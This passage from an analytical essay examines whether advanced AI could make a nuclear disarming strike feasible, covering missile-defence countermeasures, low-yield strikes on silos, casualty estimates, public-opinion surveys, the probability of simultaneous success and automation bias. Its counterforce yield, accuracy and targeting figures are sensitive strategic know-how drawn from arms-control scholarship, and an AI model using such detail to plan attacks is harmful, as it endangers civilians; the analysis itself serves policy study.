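In space, a metal-coated balloon travels exactly as a warhead does, so it can serve as a decoy. Countries can also disguise a warhead by putting it inside a balloon, or break up the rocket's last stage so that the defence has to sort through the pieces.

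Mass production would help against a limited number of decoys. Suppose 50 warheads travel with 20 convincing balloons each. The defence faces 1,050 objects and needs 2,100 kill vehicles to take two shots at each. If a $3 million interceptor could carry ten kill vehicles, 210 interceptors would be enough and would cost about $630 million without silos. But balloons are light and cheap, so the victim could add more for much less than the attacker would have to spend on extra kill vehicles.

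A better method would be to tell warheads and decoys apart. Pimpale suggests hitting each object with a laser pulse, which would push a light balloon off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. This is promising because it would give the defence information that better software alone could not provide.

The victim could also blind the sensors. The American Physical Society panel calculates that a one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide. Some of the American system's tracking radars could not follow objects in or behind it.

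Some Golden Dome contractors have proposed space-based interceptors that would work in midcourse. These would have perhaps 15 minutes to reach their targets, so a defence would need fewer of them, but the MIT physicists note that such interceptors would face the same decoys as ground-based ones.

#### Fast-burning missiles

If missiles burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the defender would need about five times as many satellites. The physicist Richard Garwin estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would be only about 5 percent heavier than an ordinary one. Stein and colleagues also describe a 1980s finding that engineers could cut the burn to 60 seconds by giving up less than 20 percent of the payload.

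If a missile's motor burned for 60 seconds and the defence still took 30 seconds to react, no number of satellites would be enough to intercept the missile before the motor stopped. An interceptor travelling at 4 kilometres a second would cover only 120 kilometres in the remaining 30 seconds, and its orbit would be at least 300 kilometres up. AI could shorten the reaction time, but clouds can hide a missile for the first 30 seconds or more of its flight.

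The victim would have to design and build these missiles before the war, which would take years. It could also give each warhead its own small rocket, so that hitting one warhead soon after the boost phase would leave the others unharmed. Russia tested this arrangement in 2017.

#### Attacks on the satellites

Armed satellites follow predictable orbits and have little protection. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended Brilliant Pebbles at about one-fortieth of the satellites' cost. Russia and China have tested missiles that can destroy satellites, although these probably cost much more than the weapons in the study.

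Pimpale replies that a victim with only a few scattered launchers left could not organise such an attack. This is reasonable for the hours after a first strike, but a state that feared one might attack earlier, while its rival was still putting the constellation into orbit. That could start a war, though a government that expected to lose its deterrent might accept the risk. American officials say Russia is developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. Such a weapon could disable satellites over a wide area without hitting each one.

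#### Weapons that avoid the defence

Nuclear-armed cruise missiles fly low through the atmosphere, where interceptors built for space cannot reach them. To defend against them, a country would have to protect its cities with many short-range batteries. Guetlein told Congress that Patriot and THAAD, the US Army's main systems of this kind, currently protect no American city. Mass production would help because the main shortage is of interceptors and radars.

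Hypersonic glide vehicles launch on a rocket, then glide and turn through the upper atmosphere, which makes their path hard to predict. Space-based interceptors could still hit the rocket during its boost phase, but the United States will not have an interceptor designed for the glide phase until 2035, according to the Arms Control Association. Pimpale thinks a surviving submarine would carry only three to five of these vehicles, because each takes up space that could hold several ordinary warheads. A state that expected to face a strong missile defence would have good reason to carry more.

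Russia's Poseidon would attack coastal cities from under water. Pimpale expects defenders to find it with active sonar and sink it with ordinary torpedoes. A Poseidon travelling at its claimed top speed of 100 knots would be much noisier than a submarine on patrol. But the defender would need sensors and weapons near every important port, and these could not stop a cruise missile fired at the same city.

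### How Russia and China have responded

Russia and China began preparing for stronger American defences long before Golden Dome. In 2018 Russian President Vladimir Putin announced several new delivery systems, which he presented as a response to the US withdrawal from the treaty limiting missile defences. Besides Poseidon, they include the Avangard glide vehicle, the nuclear-powered Burevestnik cruise missile and the Sarmat heavy missile. Putin has suggested that the Sarmat can reach the United States over the South Pole, avoiding radars that face north. Russia successfully tested the Sarmat for the second time in May 2026.

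Russia has also deployed a laser called Peresvet with at least five of its mobile missile divisions. Its main purpose is to stop satellites from photographing the launchers, but it could also damage the sensors that guide space-based interceptors.

China has developed decoys, manoeuvring warheads, glide vehicles and missiles that carry several warheads, and Pentagon analysts report that its military justifies them as ways to counter missile defence. In 2021 it reportedly tested a glide vehicle that travelled part of the way in orbit, which would let it approach from an unexpected direction. According to Stein and colleagues, Chinese officials have said they would copy the Soviet plan against President Reagan's missile defence programme, which was to attack the defence, add more missiles and improve their ability to get through.

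Pimpale accepts that a rival would see a large constellation under construction and could respond in these ways, but expects a state with better AI to find countermeasures faster. However, many of the Russian and Chinese weapons already exist or are in testing, so that state would have to counter several kinds of weapon at once from the start. If it could stop only ballistic missiles, its rival could still retaliate with cruise missiles and underwater weapons.

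These responses do not depend on the defence working. Lamb and Grego (2026), in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, argue that rivals prepare for what a defence might become because new weapons take so long to build. Russia could respond much sooner by putting more warheads on its existing missiles. This would not break any legal limit, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces expired in February 2026.

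## Disarming strikes that would kill few people

Even a completely successful disarming strike would probably kill many civilians in the target country. Most estimates for an attack on missile silos range from several hundred thousand to several million deaths. Some leaders might refuse to order such an attack even if they expected no retaliation. Very accurate weapons with very small warheads could reduce the deaths to thousands, which might make leaders more willing to strike first.

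### Why attacks on silos kill so many

Silos withstand such high pressure that a large warhead has to explode on or near the ground to destroy one. The fireball then sucks up soil, which mixes with the bomb's radioactive remains. Much of this material condenses into particles that fall within 24 hours in an intensely radioactive strip downwind, as Daugherty, Levi and von Hippel (1986) explain in *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout*. If the warhead explodes high in the air, the radioactive material spreads thinly and comes down over months or years.

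Missile silos are usually in thinly populated areas, but wind can carry fallout hundreds of kilometres to places where many more people live. In *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks on China's New Missile Silo Fields*, Philippe and Stepanov (2023) expect American war plans to assign one or two warheads to each of China's new silos. Such an attack could spread lethal doses of radiation to these more populated places.

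American officials at first gave much lower figures. In March 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, who wanted more options for limited nuclear war, told a Senate subcommittee that a limited attack on military targets might cause 15,000 to 25,000 casualties. He never explained where these numbers came from. By September he estimated about a million deaths from an attack on the silos and 500,000 from an attack on the bomber bases.

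A panel under Jerome Wiesner, the president of MIT, then reviewed the Pentagon's calculations for Congress. The panel doubted that the assumed attack was a serious attempt to destroy the missiles, and that city dwellers would find shelters stocked for 30 days. It suggested redoing the calculations with ground bursts at the silos and more realistic assumptions about shelter. In July 1975 the Pentagon reported that attacks on the missile, bomber and submarine bases would kill between 3.2 million and 16.3 million people.

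The death toll depends heavily on the height of the explosions. *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, compared government estimates for an attack on silos alone. In the lower range of estimates, two airbursts over each silo would kill 1 percent of Americans, or a little over 2 million people at the time. If one of the two weapons exploded on the surface, the toll would rise to 3 percent, or nearly 7 million.

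Daugherty and colleagues, working outside government, calculated that almost 3,000 warheads hitting 1,215 targets would kill 13 to 34 million people. The range reflects different assumptions about winds, the lethal dose of radiation and how far fires would spread. For the silos alone, they found 4.9 million deaths using assumptions like the Pentagon's, which had produced 5.6 million. The wide gap between the totals therefore came mostly from which targets each group included and how vulnerable it assumed people to be.

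Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear security specialist, replaced the average seasonal winds of earlier studies with detailed weather records, a method he described in Scientific American's *Who Would Take the Brunt of an Attack on U.S. Nuclear Missile Silos?* (2023). In his simulations, an attack on the American silos killed 1.4 million people on average, and wind direction caused most of the variation, according to The Daily Cardinal's *UW-Madison MacArthur fellow warns of nuclear fallout risk* (2026). A Newsweek article reposted by Energy Skeptic gives the full range as 340,000 to 4.6 million deaths in the first four days. *Under the Nuclear Cloud*, a related project by the Brown Institute and the Princeton Program on Science and Global Security, puts the average at 1 to 2 million if people can shelter with food and water for several days.

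| Estimate | Targets in the United States | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Schlesinger, September 1974 | Silos | About 1 million |
| Pentagon, 1975 | Missile, bomber and submarine bases | 3.2–16.3 million |
| Daugherty and colleagues, 1986 | 1,215 nuclear forces and command sites | 13–34 million |
| Philippe, 2023 | Silos | 0.34–4.6 million, average 1.4 million |

Philippe's average is lower than the 1986 figure of 4.9 million deaths for silos partly because there are fewer targets. It works out at about 3,100 deaths for each of the 450 silos, some of which are now empty, compared with about 4,400 for each of 1,116 silos and launch centres in the 1986 figure.

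Attacks on submarines at sea would add few civilian deaths. A missile submarine has a crew of roughly 100 to 160, it usually patrols far from any city, and an attacker can sink it with a conventional torpedo. Attacks on submarines in port could kill more civilians, because many naval bases are next to cities.

### How accuracy could remove the fallout

Only small weapons can crush a silo without causing local fallout. A weapon must explode below a certain height to crush the silo and above another height, the fallout threshold, to avoid local fallout. By the usual rules of thumb, the maximum height for crushing a silo grows with the cube root of the yield, while the fallout threshold grows with the yield to the power of 0.4. A weapon 1,000 times as powerful can therefore crush a silo from 10 times as high, but must explode about 16 times as high to avoid local fallout.

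In *International Security*, Lieber and Press (2017) calculate the yield of the largest weapon that can destroy a hardened target without much fallout. For a silo that can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, the limit is 0.35 kilotons, about one-fortieth the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. For a mobile launcher's shelter that can withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch, the limit is 50 kilotons.

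Lieber and Press think the guided B61-12, an American bomb dropped from aircraft, can probably achieve the circular error probable (CEP) of 10 to 15 metres that a 0.3-kiloton weapon needs to destroy a silo. A 5-kiloton missile warhead would need a CEP of only about 50 metres. Its yield is above their limit for avoiding fallout from a strike on a silo, so it would cause some, but the W88, the most powerful warhead on American submarines, has about ninety times that yield.

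### The modelled strike on North Korea

Lieber and Press used unclassified Pentagon software to compare two strikes on five hardened North Korean sites, such as weapon stores or launcher shelters. They did not know where the real sites were, so they chose hypothetical ones around the edges of the country.

| | High-yield strike | Low-yield strike |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 10 W88 warheads, two per site | 20 B61 bombs, four per site |
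| Yield of each | 455 kilotons | 0.3 kilotons |
| Total yield | 4,550 kilotons | 6 kilotons |
| Height of explosion | On the ground | High enough to minimise fallout |
| Chance of destroying each site | Over 95% | Over 95% |
| Deaths | Millions across the Korean Peninsula | Similar to a conventional operation, if the sites are outside cities |

The high-yield strike would kill people in South Korea as well as the North, and changing winds could greatly alter its result. Wind would make little difference to the low-yield strike, because it produces so little fallout. According to the paper, radiation in the areas affected by the low-yield strike would stay within the annual limits that American regulators accept for workers.

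The model is good evidence that a few accurate bombs could destroy known sites with few deaths, but a real campaign would be much larger. In *The Deliberate Employment of United States Nuclear Weapons*, Press (2022) counts several dozen likely targets among North Korea's nuclear sites alone. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of them at almost the same time, since early explosions would warn the crews at the other sites. At four bombs per site, 36 sites would require 144 bombs, and aircraft would have to carry all of them into North Korean airspace without revealing the attack.

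Press assumes that the United States would much prefer conventional weapons. He thinks it would consider nuclear ones only if the mission was critically important, conventional weapons could not do it quickly or surely enough, and nuclear weapons would make success much more likely. An attempt to destroy North Korea's nuclear forces during a war might meet all three conditions, especially if North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. Press is therefore describing escalation in an existing war, which is easier to imagine than an American attack in peacetime.

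### A dispute over twenty Chinese silos

Lieber and Press had earlier modelled a low-yield strike on the 20 or so silos China had at the time. They found that it would kill fewer than 700 people and have a better than 95 percent chance of destroying all the missiles in them. Several critics replied in Foreign Affairs in 2010, including Jan Lodal, a former Pentagon and White House official, who argued in *The Counterforce Fantasy* that no president would order such an attack. China also had mobile missiles, bombers and submarines, and the United States did not know where all of them were.

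In the same exchange, Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Ivan Oelrich objected that the blast from a small weapon doesn't last as long as the blast from a large one, so it needs a higher peak pressure to do the same damage. They also argued that ground shock does most of the damage to a silo, and that explosions in the air produce less ground shock. Lieber and Press answered that pressure from the air can crush a silo's cap, and that their strike would still kill fewer than 1,000 people if the silos could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch.

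Delivery is a more serious problem. The critics noted that the most accurate weapons, bombs and cruise missiles, were slow. American bombers would have had to fly about 600 miles over China in several waves, and the attack would have lasted for hours, so China could have fired some of the missiles before the bombers reached them. Lieber and Press conceded that the United States had no weapon that was both very fast and accurate enough, and recommended building one.

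China's silo force has since grown, and its three new fields contain more than 300 silos. Attacking 300 silos with four bombs each would take 1,200 bombs, but twenty B-2 bombers with 16 bombs each could carry only 320. At 35 deaths per silo, the rate implied by the earlier model, the strike would kill about 10,500 people. That is broadly consistent with Pimpale's estimate that accurate weapons could reduce the deaths from a disarming strike to tens of thousands.

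An AI that made ballistic missiles accurate to within 15 metres would remove the main obstacle to a fast low-yield strike on silos. It would help much less against mobile launchers whose exact position the attacker did not know. The area a weapon can devastate grows with the two-thirds power of its yield, so a 300-kiloton warhead covers about 100 times as much ground as a 0.3-kiloton one. An attacker who knew only roughly where the launchers were would have to use many more small weapons or use large ones.

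### Conventional weapons

An attacker could avoid using nuclear weapons if conventional ones were accurate enough. *Counterforce Revisited* (2005), by Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter, argues that American conventional weapons can already destroy most of the targets that nuclear weapons can. The exceptions are moderately deep targets whose exact positions the attacker knows.

Lieber and Press disagree. In their 2016 article, they compare the largest American conventional bomb, the GBU-57, which has a yield of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, with the smallest American nuclear weapon, which has a yield of about 300 tons. A conventional bomb has to hit a hardened target directly, and jamming or bad weather can cause it to miss. A miss matters more in a strike that has to destroy every missile at once than in an ordinary air campaign, where aircraft can return the next day.

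The gap between conventional and nuclear weapons is widest for mobile launchers. In the Foreign Affairs exchange, Lieber and Press estimated that an attacker would have to locate a launcher to within a few dozen yards to use conventional weapons, but only to within half a mile to use a 5-kiloton warhead. Better tracking would therefore make conventional weapons much more useful, since an attacker that could follow a launcher continuously and redirect its missile in flight would no longer need a large explosion.

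Ludvik finds that when states considered destroying a rival's small nuclear arsenal in past crises, they strongly preferred to do it with conventional weapons. In June 2025, American B-2s dropped 14 conventional GBU-57 bombs on Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the attack is weak evidence of how a president would treat China or Russia. But it suggests that a government may be willing to attack nuclear facilities if it expects few deaths and can avoid using nuclear weapons.

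### The argument that precision lowers the threshold

Pimpale lists the nuclear taboo, a widely shared sense that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable, as one of six barriers to a disarming strike. In this argument, revulsion at killing millions of civilians helps stop leaders from striking first, but precise weapons weaken that revulsion by reducing the expected deaths to tens of thousands, which Pimpale calls "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start". Leaders with such weapons would therefore be more willing to strike, at least if they could also overcome the other barriers.

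The first premise is hard to test, because fear of retaliation could explain most of the restraint since 1949. The most useful cases are those where a strong state faced a rival with few nuclear weapons. According to Ludvik, several such states considered a disarming strike, but none launched one. He attributes this mainly to the damage the weaker side could do with conventional forces, and also to alliances, geography and norms. Moral restraint may have contributed, but these cases do not show that it would have been enough alone.

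Lieber and Press suggest a more practical reason why expected civilian deaths discourage an attack. They agree that fear of retaliation is the main restraint, and a leader who plans to kill millions of people knows that any surviving enemy forces will probably respond in kind. If the strike killed very few civilians, the victim's cities would still be intact, and its government might hold back its remaining weapons for fear of losing those cities. Precision could therefore tempt even a leader who felt no pity for foreign civilians, because the likely retaliation for a failed strike would look less severe.

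A leader who ordered a low-casualty disarming strike would be taking a large risk. The target's officers, watching on radar, could not tell whether the approaching warheads had yields of 0.3 or 300 kilotons. They would see hundreds of objects heading for their silos, and might launch before the first explosion showed how small the weapons were. Survivors might also retaliate against cities out of anger, or because they expected a second wave.

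### What surveys of the public show

The second premise has better evidence, though it comes from ordinary citizens. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had Americans read a fictional news story about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear weapon. The United States could attack it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and either strike would kill about the same number of civilians. About a fifth of participants preferred the nuclear strike when both options had a 90 percent chance of success, and about half did when the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 percent. Many who opposed nuclear use worried about setting a precedent that others might follow.

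In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino varied the number of deaths in a story about a war between the United States and Iran. The United States could either continue an invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or try to shock Iran into surrender by attacking a city.

| Attack on the city | Iranian civilians killed | Share who preferred it to the invasion |
|---|---|---|
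| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

A twentyfold increase in civilian deaths reduced support for the nuclear strike by only eight percentage points. About 59 percent of people in each nuclear group said they would approve if the president had already ordered the attack. Switching from nuclear to conventional bombing, with the same number of deaths, changed preferences slightly more than adding 1.9 million deaths did.

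These results only partly support the lowered-threshold argument. If so many people would accept 2 million foreign deaths to save American soldiers, reducing the toll to 10,000 might not change public opinion much. Military effectiveness seems to matter more. Precise small weapons could still increase support for nuclear use if they worked better than conventional ones, or if they removed the danger of fallout reaching an ally.

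Later experiments show that support depends on how the question is asked. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran study in *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020) and found less support for the attack when the survey drew attention to law and ethics. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino extended the research to Britain, France and Israel and found that large parts of the public there, as in the United States, would support nuclear use if it had a clear military advantage.

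None of these experiments tested support for a surprise attack on a major nuclear power. The scenarios already involved a war or a terrorist plot, and they included how many people each option would kill. Participants did not have to fear that the numbers were wrong or that their own cities would be attacked next. A leader would have advisers and allies, and would bear much more personal responsibility for the result. Citizens' approval might make a strike politically possible without making any leader want to order it.

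Some evidence suggests that people close to government are more cautious. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly examined the records of 26 war games played by American officials and other experts. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against opponents that had none. War games are hypothetical, as questionnaires are, but they put players under more pressure, and these players knew far more about nuclear weapons than the people surveyed. Neither method provides much evidence about leaders in Moscow or Beijing, who face different political constraints.

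### How many people a precise strike would still kill

The low estimates are mostly for strikes on silos and isolated shelters. A strike on an entire nuclear arsenal would also have to hit bomber bases, submarine ports and command centres, many of them in or near cities. Daugherty and colleagues calculated that one-megaton weapons used against 99 such American targets could kill more than 10 million people even if all of them exploded in the air.

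Smaller weapons would greatly reduce that figure, since parked aircraft and docked submarines are much easier to destroy than silos. Aircraft that had already taken off would be harder to destroy. The attack in the 1986 study tried to catch them with 14 airbursts of 200 kilotons around each base, which killed everyone within 13 to 17 kilometres. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States also moved bombers to 40 civilian airports, many near large cities. An attacker could keep deaths low only by surprising the bombers on the ground or relying on air defences to stop those that escaped.

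A threatened state could also respond to precise weapons by placing more of its forces near towns, although this would endanger its own citizens. Attacks on national leaders would be very hard to carry out without killing many people, because a government's main command posts are often in its capital. If the strike failed, its low initial death toll would matter much less than the cities each side might lose in the exchange that followed.

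A nuclear strike that killed few people could also provoke a nuclear response simply because it was nuclear. Press thinks that even a North Korean explosion over the sea that killed nobody would put pressure on the United States to respond with nuclear weapons. Other governments would probably reason the same way about an American or Chinese strike. If one state gained from using a nuclear weapon, others might become more willing to use theirs. Many opponents of nuclear use in the 2013 survey were worried about this danger. The objection is much weaker against a conventional disarming strike.

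### The case that low-casualty weapons strengthen deterrence

Lieber and Press want the United States to have these weapons. In *The Nukes We Need* (2009), they argue that deterrence is hardest when a nuclear-armed state is losing a conventional war. Its leaders may face death or prison if defeated, so they have strong reasons to threaten or use nuclear weapons to obtain a ceasefire. NATO planned to do much the same if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe.

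Suppose North Korea fired one nuclear weapon at an American base overseas. If the United States had only large warheads, its president could either destroy Pyongyang or not respond with nuclear weapons. Destroying Pyongyang would be vastly disproportionate and might lead to further nuclear attacks, so North Korea might doubt that the president would do it. A threat to destroy North Korea's remaining weapons while killing few civilians would be easier to believe. Lieber and Press hope that such a threat might persuade enemy leaders to accept exile rather than escalate.

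Both this argument and the lowered-threshold argument depend on leaders being readier to use weapons that kill fewer people. That readiness can make a threat more credible only if it also makes an attack more likely in some circumstances. Supporters expect the United States to reserve such weapons for retaliation or for an enemy about to launch, but the enemy cannot be sure of this. Kristensen, McKinzie and Oelrich argued that China could not distinguish the proposed force from one built for a first strike.

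In the same exchange, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment warned that better American counterforce weapons would encourage an adversary to fire more of its missiles at the start, leaving fewer for the United States to destroy. Lodal added that the United States already had accurate low-yield bombs and cruise missiles. Kristensen and his colleagues estimated that the bomber force had roughly 500 nuclear weapons, with yields from 0.3 to 1,200 kilotons. A president could therefore order a limited nuclear response without a new generation of weapons.

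The case for low-casualty weapons is strongest when the target is a small arsenal like North Korea's and the war has already gone nuclear. Against China or Russia, a few such weapons would be enough to make a limited response credible. A force that could attack hundreds of silos within minutes would far exceed what that requires, and would give either country good reason to fire early in a crisis.

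## How sure an attacker would have to be

A disarming strike consists of many attacks that must all succeed at nearly the same time. Even if each attack is very likely to work, the strike as a whole may not be:

chance of destroying every target = (chance of destroying each one)^(number of targets)

The formula assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. An attacker with a 95 percent chance against each of 12 targets has only a 54 percent chance of destroying them all. With a 99 percent chance against each, the figure rises to 89 percent.

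| Chance against each target | All of 12 targets | All of 100 targets | All of 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 89% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 74% |

Russia and the United States each have slightly more than 12 missile submarines, and China's new fields have slightly more than 300 silos. To have a 99 percent chance of sinking all 12 submarines, an attacker would need a 99.92 percent chance of sinking each one. Missile defences might stop some of the surviving weapons, but one Russian submarine can fire about 100 warheads.

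### When successes and failures come together

In practice the attacks would not be fully independent. Submarines of the same class share a design, so an AI that learned to recognise a faint sound from one type of pump might expose every boat that carried it. A single wrong assumption by the attacker could also let every boat survive. In the 1970s American analysts overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, which made every American silo seem more vulnerable than it was.

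The table compares two extreme cases for an attacker with a 95 percent chance against each of 12 submarines.

| Result | Attacks succeed or fail separately | Attacks all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 destroyed | 54% | 95% |
| Some destroyed | 46% | Never |
| None destroyed | Practically zero | 5% |
| Average number that survive | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A leader who could not tolerate even one surviving submarine would prefer the all-or-nothing attack, because it cuts the chance of any retaliation from 46 percent to 5 percent. But if that attack failed, all 12 submarines would survive, carrying perhaps 1,200 warheads.

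A real strike would fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the tracking method rests on a false assumption and finds nothing, and that otherwise the attacker has a 99 percent chance of sinking each boat. The chance of sinking all 12 is then 84 percent. Better sensors could raise this towards 95 percent but no higher, because they would not make the assumption more likely to be true.

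For the same reason, defenders gain from having several kinds of weapon. A breakthrough in sonar might expose submarines, but it would not reveal missile trucks in a forest. If an attacker had a 90 percent chance of completely destroying each of three unrelated forces, it would have a 73 percent chance of destroying all three.

### How much retaliation deters

McGeorge Bundy thought the prospect of losing one city would deter any real political leader. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 supports his view. According to Deborah Shapley's biography *Promise and Power*, Robert McNamara, then defense secretary, privately decided that a single Soviet warhead from Cuba on one American city was unacceptable. When Kennedy's advisers discussed whether the United States could destroy the missiles in Cuba before they were launched, the president asked what difference it made, since the Soviets could "blow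 us up now anyway". Preble and Ruiz recount that he later told McNamara that the missiles in Cuba alone, which they had thought numbered about two dozen, "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". The United States could have delivered thousands of warheads at the time.

Still, Kennedy imposed a naval blockade on Cuba, knowing it might lead to war. He accepted some risk of losing many cities, though he would not have chosen to lose one.

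In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues that a state with nuclear superiority can run greater risks in a crisis because it expects to suffer less if war comes. Using data on 52 pairings of nuclear-armed opponents in crises, he finds that the superior side was more likely to win. Lieber and Press have moved towards a similar position. In 2006 they described an American nuclear advantage and acknowledged its dangers, but by 2020 they were arguing that competing for such advantages was rational, according to Preble and Ruiz.

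Charles Glaser answered Kroenig in a 2019 exchange, *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues). Glaser accepted that one warhead is far worse than none, and ten far worse than one. But he thought the economy and society might collapse once tens of warheads had hit major cities and transport hubs, so further warheads would do little additional harm. Kroenig replied that millions of people would still be alive after such an attack and that officials have a duty to protect them. He also pointed out that Harold Brown, the defense secretary in 1979, told Congress that the United States should target Soviet nuclear forces to limit damage, even though the Soviet Union had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons.

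Such testimony shows what officials wanted to plan for, which may differ from the losses they would have accepted. In an interview in the WGBH archive, a speaker recalls that McNamara, as defense secretary, set the level of destruction needed for deterrence with "an ample margin of safety" and also wanted some ability to limit damage to the United States. Yet McNamara had privately concluded that one warhead was too many. Henry Kissinger was similarly inconsistent. Fitzsimmons (2018), reviewing Kroenig's book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, recalls that Kissinger famously asked in public what strategic superiority was, yet Kroenig notes that Kissinger worried about losing it.

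Glaser and Kroenig disagree mainly about whether the difference between tens and hundreds of warheads matters. They agree that numbers matter below ten, and a strike aided by superhuman AI might leave fewer than that. Reducing the expected retaliation from 36 warheads to 3.6 could therefore make a leader bolder in a crisis, even if 3.6 were still far too many to accept in peacetime.

Small arsenals seem to deter even when their owners have hardly tested them. India, Pakistan and North Korea have each set off six nuclear explosions, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. In a chapter of Narang and Sagan's *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (2022), Jeffrey Lewis and Ankit Panda find little evidence that these countries judged their forces by American Cold War standards, but conclude that even a small, unproven force can restrain an opponent. They quote the strategist Bernard Brodie,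 who wrote in 1958 that deterrence depends partly on the attacker's "confidence in the correctness of his predictions". A North Korean missile can therefore deter an attacker that doubts it will work, unless the attacker is sure it will fail.

The level of risk a leader would accept also depends on what the leader expects to happen without a strike. Suppose striking first carries a 10 percent chance of losing ten cities, an average loss of one city. If there is a 1 percent chance that the rival will otherwise attack and destroy 100 cities, the average loss from waiting is also one city. If the leader puts that chance at 50 percent, the average loss from waiting is 50 cities, and striking looks much safer. A leader might therefore accept odds in a crisis that they would not consider in ordinary times. These averages leave out the people the strike would kill and the possibility that the estimates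 are wrong.

### Why AI may not end deterrence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they acknowledge that AI could improve every part of a disarming strike, and that a very fast advance could change their conclusion. Their argument depends on how certain an attacker would need to be.

An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and silos at the same time. Much better submarine tracking would not be enough if the mobile launchers survived. Winter-Levy also stresses that nobody could test the plan, since a rehearsal against real forces might look like the start of a war.

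Lalwani then imagines telling the president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty. The president might doubt that the system was foolproof. Even a president who believed it was might hesitate to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Lalwani adds that to be certain it had found every weapon, a state would also have to be certain it had seen through every countermeasure.

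AI may make it harder for an attacker to be sure by helping defenders deceive. Lalwani cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that states could use AI to design military deception that offsets better surveillance. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) contrasts Geist's caution with the view of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create openings for a disarming preventive strike. Geist has also argued that some of the search problems may be impossible to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

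The argument is persuasive for the near future. A leader would need far more than a good plan, and the multiplication above supports the claim about simultaneous success. The point about the president's doubt is weaker, because that doubt could fade as people came to rely on AI.

#### If the AI has usually been right

A president might have used superhuman AI for years and seldom seen it make a mistake, perhaps including at tasks that a nuclear strike would depend on. For example, a navy could ask an AI where a rival's submarines were, send its own boats to check, and compare the predicted tracks with satellite photographs when the submarines returned to port. Nobody could rehearse the whole strike, but the attacker could test much of the tracking.

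The system's record of correct predictions would have to be very long. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a system that has made 300 independent predictions without a mistake could still plausibly have an error rate as high as 1 percent. At that rate, it would have an 11 percent chance of being wrong about at least one of 12 submarines. After 3,000 predictions without a mistake, the highest plausible error rate would fall to 0.1 percent, and the chance of at least one error among the 12 to about 1 percent.

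This calculation assumes that war would resemble the conditions in which the AI built its record. A rival could keep its best decoys hidden, change its patrol routes or maintain radio silence until a crisis. The AI might then have an excellent peacetime record and still fail against every submarine for the same reason. More peacetime successes would do little to rule this out.

An article on The Republic of Agora (2025) makes the related point that good average performance is not enough for AI in nuclear command, because leaders need assurances about the worst case. It adds that, for certain classes of AI problems, it is becoming possible to prove that a system will never fail under standard operating conditions. Such a proof would be valuable, but it could not show that China had no secret decoys.

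Leaders may also trust an AI before it is reliable enough. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. A president who had followed an AI's advice successfully for years might therefore not doubt it enough. If he attacked because of the AI's mistaken claim of certainty, the result could be worse for both countries than if the claim were correct, because the victim would still be able to retaliate.

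A well-designed AI might make a strike less likely by reporting its uncertainty. It could give an 84 percent chance of success and explain that nearly a third of the 16 percent risk of failure came from one assumption nobody could check. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's president would then have a clear warning that the plan might fail, rather than a claim of certainty to doubt.

### The arsenals of other states

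Even a perfect strike on one rival would leave other nuclear powers untouched. If China disarmed the United States, it would still face Britain and France, which have about 400 deployed warheads between them. They might not want to lose their own cities to avenge an ally, but China could not be sure they would hold back, especially if they feared being attacked next.

Russia has much less obligation to defend China, but it would watch an American attack on China closely. American silo missiles would have to fly over Russia to reach China, and Russian officers might not believe they were headed for China. Firing two warheads at each of 300 Chinese silos would use 600 of the 1,770 warheads the United States has deployed, and firing three at each would use 900, about half. Russia would still have all of its roughly 1,800 deployed warheads. The United States has almost 2,000 more warheads in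 storage, but it could not load them in time for the first hours.

Missile defences that could stop whatever missiles China had left after a disarming strike would not stop an intact Russian force. American planners already worry about facing two large nuclear rivals. Preble and Ruiz quote a bipartisan congressional commission's 2023 conclusion that the United States needs a nuclear force that is larger, different in composition, or both.

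Goldstein and Salib suggest that if AI could disable nuclear arsenals, the first nuclear-armed state to develop AGI would quickly become the only nuclear power. It would have to disarm eight other states, though it might spare its allies. If it had a 95 percent chance of disarming each of the eight, it would have a 66 percent chance of disarming them all. Attacking them one at a time would warn the rest, and attacking them together would mean hitting far more targets at once.

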